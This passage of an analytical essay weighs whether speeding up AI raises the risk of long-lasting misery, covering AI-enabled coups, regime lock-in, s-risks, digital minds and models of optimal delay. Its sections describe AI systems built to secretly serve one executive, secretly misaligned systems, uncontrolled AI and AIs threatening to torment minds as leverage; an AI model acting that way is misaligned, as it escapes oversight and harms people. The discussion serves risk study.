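Davidson's most practical objection is that this danger unfolds slowly, so people can deal with problems as they appear, with AI's help. Speeding up AI would weaken this defence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that regulation lags behind AI, and that societies took decades to learn to cope with spam and addictive social media. Firms and students also speed up the process when they stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have. METR estimates that the length of task AI can manage doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 13 times between one US presidential election and the next.

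Slower progress would not remove the incentives, however. A country that automated over forty years instead of ten would reach the same position unless it used the extra time to protect people's power, for example by spreading ownership of the machines or keeping people in command of the police.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and no one with influence still wants people to be fed.

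### Seizure of power by a small group

A would-be dictator has always needed other people to fight, run the government and maintain basic services. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company executive could sell systems that secretly serve him, including to an army. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and weapons design.

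Existing checks and balances may fail. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that they evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that a large, fast AI workforce might let someone bypass them completely. For example, someone might carry out a plan in three days when a court needs three months to hear the case.

Faster progress also makes a given lead more valuable. At METR's doubling rate, a group six months ahead has systems that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rivals' can. If doubling took a year, the tasks would be only 1.4 times as long. A comfortable lead, which encouraged caution in the race model, is also what a group plotting a coup needs. A policy that speeds up all developers equally may still increase the risk of a coup, because a group that keeps its work secret for a month would then be hiding more progress.

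Better alignment would not solve this problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that AI that reliably does what it is told is less likely to take over by itself but more useful to a person who wants to take over. The paper allows that people might avoid both catastrophes "if we get lucky". A comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the two dangers can combine, because plotters would have to trust AI systems with military power and could not easily use other people to check them. If the systems were secretly misaligned, the plotters would lose power along with everyone else.

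Rule by a few is the closest of these outcomes to Pettigrew's slave-keeping oligarchy. But the technology that would make the oligarchy secure would also remove the economic reason to keep slaves, because machines would do the work better and for less than the cost of feeding a person. Cruelty would need some other motive, such as revenge, religious zeal or the enjoyment of domination. Many past rulers had such motives but were partly restrained by their need for willing subordinates, whom machines could replace. A ruler who wanted only wealth and safety could keep everyone else content with a small share of that wealth. A coup therefore makes misery more likely mainly by leaving everyone's fate to the character of very few people, selected for their willingness to stage a coup.

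### Why such rule might last

Pettigrew's miserable future lasts a billion years. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing in any century would last ten thousand years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a regime would need a risk of about one in 14 million per century, far lower than that of any human institution so far.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make this kind of stability possible. It describes technical ways a regime like Pettigrew's oligarchy could counter its main threats: disputed successions, a change of heart among the masters, and revolts.

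Succession matters less if the founders' wishes do not have to pass from parent to child. A regime could store an AI system that holds those wishes in detail, correct copying errors digitally and keep duplicates in many places. It could then consult the system on new cases indefinitely.

A change in values is harder to rule out, because a system that keeps learning may also come to judge differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy for important decisions, or asking several copies with different backgrounds and following the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that five copies each have an independent 1% chance of departing from the founders' wishes in a given case. A majority would then do so in about one in 100,000 cases. But voting will not help if a shared flaw leads all the copies to make the same mistake. A very cautious regime could also forbid the kinds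 of reasoning that might change its values, even if this stopped progress in philosophy.

A regime with unchallenged economic and military power could guard against revolts by building loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents and by watching everyone closely enough to stop them making weapons or leaving. If it spread across several planets, it could outlive the Earth. Finnveden and colleagues name only a few things that could still end it, such as a stronger alien civilisation or usable energy eventually running out.

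They claim that all this is feasible but say much less about how likely it is. They assume that someone has solved alignment and that one institution already dominates the world. They also concede that perhaps almost nobody would set up a regime whose goals they could never revise. Holden Karnofsky, who has used lock-in in his own case for the importance of this century, calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. The billion-year figure deserves the same caution. A regime that lasted a hundred thousand years would fall far short of Pettigrew's standard, but it would still last about twenty times as long as writing has existed.

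Speed matters even if nobody is trying to seize power. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that care would matter more than speed even with no risk of extinction, because the first advanced systems shape the ones that follow and different beginnings may lead to very different futures. Whatever becomes permanent early will reflect the rulers and values of the time. Finnveden and colleagues note that humane institutions may need some stability to survive. But people who take longer to decide what to make permanent have more chances to find out that they were wrong.

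### Would fast, open development spread power?

Accelerationists, by contrast, see the danger of a coup as a reason to release powerful AI quickly and openly. They say everyone would then get it at about the same time, so no group could use it against people who have nothing comparable, whereas restrictions would leave it with a few licensed companies and the officials who license them.

Restricting AI does carry this danger. The export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how fast a government can cut off public access. Duvenaud's worry about restricted civilian AI is close to the accelerationists', and a worldwide pause would need an enforcer with alarming powers. More than one company also knows how to build advanced AI. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI that include 30 frontier models for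 2022 and 164 for 2025.

The hardware is much more concentrated. According to the same study, a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models. Three firms make the fast memory used alongside them, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips. Sellers don't control chips after delivery, but the buyers are concentrated too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the world's cloud-computing market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Most of that business is probably still ordinary computing, so the figure is only a rough guide to who controls AI chips.

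*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that the gap tends to grow because companies spend customers' payments on more computing power, a cycle that favours those that already have the most. Even if university researchers are free to study the most advanced systems, they may lack the computers to test the companies' claims about them.

New methods could loosen this hold, because they let developers train a model across many scattered sites with less communication between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that this will let more groups train advanced models, but that the largest cloud companies will stay ahead because they can adopt the same methods and still own far more chips.

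Openly releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has a similar limit. Anyone can copy the weights, but a coup would need a workforce of perhaps millions of copies, and running those takes chips. A citizen who downloads the model would still be much weaker than a government running a million copies of it. Open weights help outsiders inspect a model for hidden loyalties and make it harder for one group to keep an ability to itself. But they also give the model to people who would misuse it, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

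The accelerationist argument combines two policies, openness and speed, that governments can choose separately. Openness may well spread power, but speed does so only if access widens faster than the leaders pull ahead, which is doubtful given the evidence about chips and money. Faster permits for data centres, for example, mainly help companies that can afford to build them. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power could more consistently ask for wide access to today's models, public computing power for universities, and slower development of the most advanced models.

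### Comfortable, neglected and cruel futures

Whether lost power leads to misery depends on how those who hold power, human or not, treat everyone else.

People could plausibly live comfortably after losing power, because even a small share of a much larger economy could be enough. Suppose automation makes the economy a thousand times larger and people's share of it falls from nearly all to 1% (both figures are invented). People would still have about ten times as much as before. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, argues that peaceful disempowerment could even be good from an impartial point of view. His example is also the aristocracy, whose decline few people now regret. In this comparison people are in the aristocrats' position, but the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who needed the same food and air and made laws for people in general. An AI-run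 economy might have no such needs. Duvenaud imagines AI systems or their supporters arguing that the resources that keep one "legacy human" alive could support millions of more deserving virtual beings.

If that argument won, people would live in a neglected future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path to it, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This would happen even if nobody wished people harm, as long as AI companies could outbid people for farmland and electricity and no government stepped in.

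Misery from neglect is unlikely to last, though, because people who cannot get food die. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi thinks it unlikely that humans would survive gradual disempowerment for long. That would mean extinction after some terrible decades. For neglect to produce a long miserable future, people would need enough to raise children but too little to live decently, for generations. Many farming societies lived close to that line for centuries, so the idea is not absurd. But they had land to farm, and in this future someone more powerful might want that land for solar panels. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that entertainment and pleasant drugs might stay cheap when necessities do not, which would make such lives less painful, though still not good.

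A cruel future needs someone or something with a reason to make people suffer, such as a vengeful dictator. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could carry an anti-human ideology, which could do more damage than any human creed because it would not die out with its victims. Cruelty is probably the least likely of these outcomes, since most people who want power want it for something else, and an indifferent AI has no use for human pain. But it is also the most likely to last. Neglected people die or recover, whereas a regime that wants its victims to suffer has a reason to keep them alive, and the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* might let it do so for a very long time. On the narrow reading, an acceleration policy therefore adds most to the risk of long misery when it helps a few people get far ahead of everyone else in secret.

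## Check whether suffering on a vast scale becomes more likely

Suffering on a vast scale can arise without anyone intending it. Factory farming grew because people wanted cheap meat, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion land animals a year, according to DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Advanced AI could lead to the same pattern with far more victims, most of them not human. How much an acceleration policy matters here therefore depends heavily on whether one counts only human lives or all sentient beings.

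### By-product, malice and nature

DiGiovanni, whose guide appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, sorts s-risks by cause, following a scheme by the researcher Tobias Baumann. An incidental s-risk arises when the most efficient way to reach an ordinary goal causes suffering as a side effect. An agential s-risk arises when someone inflicts suffering on purpose, out of sadism or revenge, or to pressure an enemy. A natural s-risk arises without anyone causing it. If there are animals on other planets, they may starve and get sick as wild animals do on Earth, and a civilisation able to help them might prefer to leave nature alone.

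Faster AI would affect any suffering that already exists on distant planets only by changing whether anyone ever relieves it. It matters more for the suffering that people and AI systems might create.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI that needed millions of worker robots might give them something like pain, if it had no objection to suffering. Pain steers animals away from damage, and since it evolved so widely, it may be the simplest way to do that. The workers might also feel little joy. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific responses, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed would have little use for friendships among them. But the theory is about humans and may not apply to machines.

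An AI might also cause suffering by running simulations. To predict how other civilisations behave, it could simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals felt hunger and fear. Sotala and Gloor follow Bostrom in calling the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

They also report an objection from the writer Ben West, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Most large-scale cruelty has been a means to something else, and better technology can make it unnecessary, as machines reduced the demand for slaves and as meat grown from cells might one day replace livestock farms. This is a reason for hope, but it depends on the cheapest method also being painless, and nobody knows whether that would be true for digital workers.

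Carl Shulman gives another argument for optimism. Some future civilisations might spend a share of their resources on producing as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and others might do the same with suffering. If pleasure and suffering take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. This makes a long miserable future less likely on the wide reading. It does much less to rule out an s-risk, which can occur even in a mostly happy universe.

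### Digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, about when computers might first have experiences. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then told everyone to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system of roughly today's kind, built by 2040, and asked how fast such minds would multiply, measured in welfare capacity, which is how much a being can be benefited or harmed.

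| Combined welfare capacity equal to that of | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few people expected growth to take centuries. Assuming an early arrival also skews the answers, since digital minds are probably easy to build if someone builds one by 2040. Caviola and Saad warn that people who think digital minds are important were more likely to be in the sample. The seven professional forecasters gave a median chance of 15% that digital minds would arrive by 2040, while the AI research and policy experts gave 50%. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they had the least professional stake in the subject.

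The main reason to expect fast growth is the overhang, meaning that a company with enough chips to train a digital mind can probably use them to run a great many copies. Respondents compared this to the release of a new version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people can use immediately. One respondent estimated that a trillion digital minds would need about 10²⁷ computing operations a second if each needed as many as a human brain. The respondent thought that much effective computing power might exist by the time the first digital mind appeared.

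Digital minds could have a large capacity for welfare without suffering much. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median respondent rated the overall welfare of digital minds ten years on at 5, just above neutral, while a fifth expected it to be negative. Optimistic respondents pointed out that developers could design minds to enjoy their work and that happy workers might be more productive, but nobody knows whether they would be. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's worry that anxious or unhappy minds might produce more, in which case competition would favour companies that ran them. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be mostly happy, but only because he thinks happiness and profit will coincide.

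Another problem is that people may create digital minds by accident. The median guess was that people would intend to create only 37% of digital minds, though many answers were near zero and many were near 100%. A developer who doesn't know that a system has experiences has no reason to check whether those experiences are bad. Respondents also expected the public to underestimate how much these minds could gain or suffer.

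How speed makes this worse depends on when lawmakers act. Suppose a million digital minds exist in the first year, their number grows tenfold every year, and lawmakers take three years to pass rules on their treatment (all three figures are invented). By then there would be a billion digital minds, or 27 billion if faster AI progress raised the growth to thirtyfold. If lawmakers waited for the first digital mind to appear before starting on the rules, its arriving two years earlier would not change either number. But if they were already preparing rules for a fixed date, an arrival two years earlier would mean a hundred times as many unprotected minds by that date, at tenfold growth. A later arrival therefore helps more when lawmakers prepare early.

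In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He feared an explosion of artificial suffering while there was no agreed theory of consciousness. When Caviola and Saad asked about a shorter ban, until 2040, on creating digital minds, opinion was mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare. Opponents thought a ban would delay building in protections, and that digital minds might then arrive when more was at stake. For example, if chips kept accumulating during the ban, far more minds could appear at once when it ended.

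The ban's scope depends on what "knowingly" means. A ban on deliberate attempts would miss any digital mind that appeared as a by-product of ordinary AI development. The median respondent thought there was a 4.5% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2025, and a developer who accepted that figure would be taking a known risk with each large training run. A ban that covered known risks could therefore stop most advanced AI research, and its supporters would have to defend a general slowdown, including its drawbacks.

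Caviola and Saad list the philosopher Leonard Dung among those who warn that people could make digital minds suffer by continuing to treat AI systems as mere tools. Few developers had done anything about this risk when the survey came out in 2025. Anthropic had assessed the welfare of one of its models, published the results with the model's documentation and started a research programme on the subject. Caviola and Saad knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that its work might produce digital minds, and of no government with a plan for them.

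Such assessments are a start, but a model that has learned from human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any, so its reports are weak evidence. Rules to protect digital minds may also conflict with rules to protect people. If an AI may be dangerous, it is sensible to watch it constantly and shut it down at the first sign of trouble, but this could be cruel if the AI has experiences. Better alignment would ease the conflict, because people would have less need to use force to control a system that shared their goals.

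### Threats and failed bargains between AIs

Suppose two AI systems control large territories and one of them cares about preventing suffering. The other demands some of its resources and threatens to create a billion tormented minds if the first system refuses. The first system estimates that four in five such threats are bluffs. It counts giving in as a loss of 30 units and the torment as a loss of 100 (all figures are invented). Refusing means an average loss of 20, so it refuses, and one time in five the rival carries out the threat.

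The rival gains nothing from the torment itself, but a threat isn't credible if its maker can easily drop it, so the rival may have bound itself in advance to carry it out. This could happen even if no participant enjoys suffering. If the first system cared about people in particular, the hostages could be human, so conflict is one of the few dangers in this section that also matter on the narrow reading.

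Bargaining can also fail without any threat, because the parties disagree about what is fair. One AI might insist on equal shares and another on shares proportional to what each contributed. If both refuse any offer they consider unfair, to avoid being exploited, they may go to war even though there was a division both would have preferred. If they had shared either standard, they would have reached a deal.

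Haste makes both kinds of failure more likely. DiGiovanni points out that developers in a race tend to drop safeguards against rare disasters, because these don't improve a system's ordinary performance. Companies that train their systems separately may also leave them with incompatible standards of fairness and no reliable way to check one another's intentions. With more time, the companies could test how their systems negotiate with one another before giving them real power.

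Developers could also use methods from cooperative AI, such as surrogate goals, which are harmless extra aims that act as decoys. They might train an AI to dislike the destruction of a worthless token as much as it dislikes the torment of a billion minds. A rival could then gain as much by threatening the token, and carrying out that threat would hurt no one. The method works only if the rival believes the AI really cares about the token and the training hasn't disturbed the AI's other goals, and both conditions need careful study.

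Making the systems easier to inspect would be of limited help. If the first AI in the example could inspect its rival, it would know which threats were serious and could give in only to those. But the rival would learn that serious threats work and have a reason to make more of them. Developers would also need to build systems that refuse to reward extortion, and to make that refusal visible before anyone threatens them.

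A single dominant AI would have no rivals to fight, but rule by one system or a small group has its own dangers. The number of pairs that could come into conflict rises from one with two powerful systems to 45 with ten. Spreading powerful AI widely to prevent a coup may therefore create more chances for bargaining to fail.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. The reasoning borrows from theories of why human states go to war, but AIs much cleverer than people might find deals that people would miss. DiGiovanni grants that they would have an incentive to find them, since a fight leaves all sides worse off, though rational states have that incentive too.

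### Near misses

Most goals an AI could have give no weight to suffering. In a near miss, the AI cares about minds but gets something important wrong, which is dangerous because it may create or preserve large numbers of them. DiGiovanni gives a harmless example from OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly. A bug reversed the aim, and the model learned to produce the worst-rated text it could. It could do so only because the researchers had given it a good measure of what people disliked.

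An AI might also learn human values too faithfully. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its morals from the historical record could give such beliefs more weight than the pain. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, imagines an AI whose designers want it to create as many happy simulated people as possible. The AI leaves out some detail to save computing power, and the simulated people go mad.

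Tomasik suspects that this risk is highest when safety work is half finished. With no safety work, the AI's goals have nothing to do with people. With thorough work, people stay in control and can correct a mistake. Half-finished work produces a near miss, in which the AI's goals are close to human values but nobody can switch it off. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities. It assumes that half of near misses cause vast suffering. It also assumes that 1% of successes do, because people in control of AI might still mistreat digital minds.

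| Safety work | Unrelated goals | Near miss | Success | Chance of vast suffering if 20% of AIs with unrelated goals cause it | Chance if only 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 88% | 2% | 10% | 18.7% | 2.9% |
| Half finished | 40% | 10% | 50% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Thorough | 8% | 2% | 90% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

The chance of a near miss rises and then falls in both cases. But the total chance of vast suffering falls at every step if AIs with unrelated goals often cause suffering, and rises at first if they seldom do. The argument therefore depends on how harmless an indifferent AI would be. Sotala and Gloor think it might be far from harmless, because it could use suffering workers and run painful simulations. Partly for that reason, they expect most alignment work to reduce the risk of vast suffering as well as the risk of extinction. Most people do not want vast suffering, so an AI that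 did what people wanted would avoid it.

DiGiovanni is less confident, and concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce s-risks. Besides making near misses more likely for a time, better alignment could help a malevolent person use AI to hurt others, and an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life widely without making sure that it went well. The comparison in the table also depends on how bad a near miss would be. If one caused ten times as much suffering as an indifferent AI would, half-finished safety work would have the worst outcome in the table, even in the more favourable case.

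That still isn't a good reason to stop safety work now. Developers already train their models on human writing and human ratings, so even a carelessly made system has some grasp of what people like and hate. The first row is therefore no longer possible, and stopping would probably leave the world in the middle row. In both cases, it would be better to move from there towards thorough work. Speeding up AI does the most damage if it brings powerful systems into use when alignment is good enough to get close to human values but not good enough to correct a mistake.

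Some safety work aims to prevent near misses. Sotala and Gloor describe a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky never to give an AI a complete description of human values, because a single reversed sign could then make it pursue the opposite of everything people want. Developers could also add a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. They would have to choose it carefully, because a fallback goal of reducing suffering would give rivals a reason to threaten to cause suffering. This kind of work may be easier than full alignment, since it only has to rule out the worst outcomes. But a company in a hurry has little reason to pay for it, because it doesn't improve the product.

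### Choices that spread through space

Tomasik expects almost any sufficiently advanced AI to settle space, whatever its goals, if only to build more computers. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that settlers from Earth could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If the first ships carried a design for digital workers that suffered, every new settlement could copy it.

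Distance would make the mistake hard to correct. A message from Earth would take tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way, and the settlers who received it might no longer care what people on Earth thought. DiGiovanni warns that if settlement starts before people have thought hard together about their values, the resulting civilisations may be too far apart to coordinate on anything, including preventing suffering.

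Generous rules for an AI could also lead to suffering. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI whose creators tell it to give each living person a planet or galaxy and let them do as they like there. As an illustration, if one in a million of eight billion people used theirs for torture, there would be about 8,000 such places. Nature lovers could cause suffering unintentionally by putting wildlife on empty planets, where the animals' descendants would face predators, hunger and disease for as long as life lasted.

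Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses the equivalent of 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally, and valued happy lives above all, might build its colonies with suffering robots rather than spend time designing robots that don't suffer. But the loss is a tiny proportion of what is at stake. A century of deliberation would take up one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it improved that future by more than that fraction.

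AI could lead to settlement long before people can agree on rules for it. Slowing AI would help only if people used the extra time to agree on rules, such as a requirement that settlers be able to receive and carry out corrections. This rule would need to be hard to abuse, because whoever controlled the corrections would control the settlements.

### Would people or an uncontrolled AI cause more suffering?

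Tomasik doubts that an AI beyond human control would cause more suffering than one that people controlled. He compares a typical uncontrolled AI with one guided by human values, and scores each possible source of suffering in arbitrary units. He describes the scores as made up.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | AI guided by human values |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering workers and parts of programs | −20 | −30 |
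| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not scored |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not scored | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not scored | −15 |
| Wild animals and simulated nature | not scored | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways of enlarging the universe or making it last longer | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways of reducing suffering | not scored | +50 |

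Human empathy improves some of the scores in the second column. People who minimise pain in animal experiments might do the same for simulated minds. But people also want things that an indifferent AI would not. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips could build its factories and then run them with simple, perhaps unconscious machinery. People might want vast numbers of simulated lives, and some of these could include violent games with conscious monsters.

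Tomasik does not add up the columns, but they total −210 for the uncontrolled AI and about −228 for the one guided by human values, so by these scores human control is slightly worse. If the simulations that people value scored −80 instead of −100, human control would come out ahead. Slightly different guesses for a few of the other entries would also reverse the order. If the uncontrolled AI wanted less of something rather than more, it might try to shrink the universe, which Tomasik thinks could change its −100 entry to +50. Its total would then be −60.

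He leaves the question open for this reason, and says that considerations he has not thought of might outweigh all the others. The comparison is also dated, since he wrote parts of the essay in 2014 and based the first column on an AI with goals quite unlike ours. An uncontrolled AI that had learned from human writing might share some human interests, including an interest in creating minds, without sharing human kindness, and so could combine the worst entries of both columns.

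On the narrow reading, most of these entries no longer apply unless simulated people count as human. An indifferent AI would also be more likely to kill people than to torment them. On the wide reading, a policy that makes AI harder to control does not clearly increase vast suffering for that reason alone. A policy that keeps people in charge could still lead to vast suffering if it lets them run billions of digital minds before they can tell whether those minds are in pain.

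## Check what waiting would risk

The case against delaying advanced AI is that the world is already dangerous. A government can use today's AI to watch its citizens, so each year of waiting gives someone more time to build a lasting tyranny. A great war could destroy the trust that countries need to agree on rules for AI. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might remove these dangers if it did what its makers intended. In that case, delay would leave people exposed to these dangers for longer, and they would still have to build the superintelligence afterward.

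### Dangers that build up and dangers people face once

Bostrom uses the term "state risk" for a danger that accumulates with every year spent in a vulnerable condition, such as the danger of nuclear war. People face a "transition risk" only once, when they move to a new technology, no matter how long they delay the move. Bostrom called this a "step risk", and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the newer name to the philosopher Toby Ord. Delay increases the total state risk, but it reduces the transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

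*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the existential risk that delaying AI would add with the risk it would remove, using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural disasters together. By McAleese's count, the state risks, which accumulate for as long as we wait, come to about 0.003% a year. For AI, McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Even if the guess about research is ten times too high, delay would still remove about 30 times as much risk as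 it added.

Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen man-made dangers combine to about 8% this century, almost as much as his 10% for AI. If aligned superintelligence came first, it could help people survive these other dangers. McAleese considers this the best argument for speed. But spread evenly over the century, 8% is only 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the one point that a year of research is supposed to remove. The danger may not be spread evenly, since AI well short of superintelligence could make engineered pandemics much easier to cause. McAleese concludes that a further year of delay might still help, but that waiting for centuries would probably be unwise.

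Most of these dangers threaten extinction rather than a long miserable future. The state risks that could lead to such a future are mostly political, such as a dictatorship that becomes permanent, or a world war whose winner rules everyone else. McAleese gives no figures for those risks, and Ord's estimates can't be used as a substitute.

### How long a delay would pay

In an illustration with invented numbers, building superintelligence now carries a 1% chance of lasting misery. Each year of preparation cuts that chance by 3% of its current value, so the first year removes 0.03 percentage points and later years remove less. Each year of waiting also adds 0.02 points, because a lasting tyranny might form in the meantime. The first year of delay therefore lowers the total risk by 0.01 points. After about 13 years, the chance from building superintelligence has fallen to 0.67%, and another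 year would remove only about 0.02 points, so further delay no longer lowers the total risk.

Let *p* be the chance of misery at the transition, *r* the share of that chance that a year of preparation removes, and *w* the risk that a year of waiting adds. If *pr* is larger than *w*, waiting keeps lowering the total risk for ln(*pr*/*w*) ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years. Otherwise, waiting does not lower it.

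| Chance at the transition now | Yearly fall in that chance | Added by each year of waiting | Delay pays for | Total risk with that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.02 points | 13 years | 0.93% |
| 2% | 3% | 0.02 points | 36 years | 1.39% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.02 points | no time | 0.50% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.02 points | no time | 1.00% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.02 points | 18 years | 0.69% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.02 points | 10 years | 0.31% |
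| 1% | 3% | 0.01 points | 36 years | 0.69% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.03 points | no time | 1.00% |

Small differences in the three inputs can change the recommended delay from decades to none. Nobody can measure any of them to within a factor of two, so a precise recommendation from this kind of model deserves little trust. Waiting is not worthwhile if safety work is slow, because it gains too little, and only a short wait is worthwhile if the work is very fast, because the work soon removes most of the danger. Bostrom (2026) finds the same pattern in his models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

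In the first row, the best delay lowers the total risk only from 1% to 0.93%. A 30-year delay brings it back to 1%, and a 50-year delay raises it to 1.22%. A pause that nobody can end could therefore raise the risk by more than a well-timed pause would lower it.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder, weighs the same two kinds of risk for existential catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also warns that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept even bigger risks. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to deploy AGI sooner, which would cancel some of the safety benefit.

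### When faster progress lowers the risk of catastrophe

In the illustration, each year of waiting carries the same risk. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead let the yearly risk depend on technology. They find that faster progress across all technologies usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, or leaves it unchanged, even when it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

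In their simplest model, the chance of catastrophe in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. If one stage of technology carries a danger of 0.1% a year and lasts twenty years (both figures are invented), people run a total risk of about 2% during it. If they get through it in ten years, they run about 1%. Adding up all the stages gives the cumulative risk,

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ *Ȧ* d*A*,

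where *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) the danger per year at that level, and *Ȧ* the speed of progress. Humanity survives for good with probability e^(−*X*). Speed appears only as a divisor, so going faster cannot increase *X*. If technology never becomes safe enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. A temporary acceleration then changes only the date. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because people then live with the same danger every year until it kills them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear stand-offs again.

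This result depends on technology eventually becoming safe. The second model gives a reason to expect that. Each year, a planner decides what share of possible consumption, *x*, people enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly danger is proportional to *A*^α *x*^β. Because α is positive, new technology (a higher *A*) increases the danger if *x* stays the same. But as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so the planner gives up a growing share for safety. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the danger rises and then falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. The two economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that some problems get worse and then better as countries grow richer. Faster progress brings the safe period closer, and the prospect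 of a richer future makes the planner more careful now.

In their simulation, the danger today is 0.1% a year and starts to fall around 2049, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small, and it depends on the planner using the wealth well.

Speed has a different effect if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, working twice as fast doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If haste makes each invention riskier, the total rises. If doubling the speed tripled the yearly danger, the total would go up by half. Good policy can make acceleration safer here too, but this partly depends on whether one precaution can cover many experiments.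 Testing wastewater for new diseases covers many at once, while every laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment. Superintelligence seems to fit this model better than the first one, because much of the danger comes from building the system before anyone understands it.

#### What poor policy changes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is fatal. The yearly danger after *t* years equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + *t*)², which falls at the same rate however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and nobody survives. The paper gives the general rule, and these two growth rates are illustrations of it. The safety factor could stand for laws and institutions that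 mature at their own pace, and many people fear that AI will advance faster than they do.

In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list three things someone would have to believe to prefer faster AI on these grounds. The first is that AI will soon speed up technology across the board. The second is that danger depends mainly on the state of technology, or rises not much more than proportionally with the speed of development. The third is that policymakers strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

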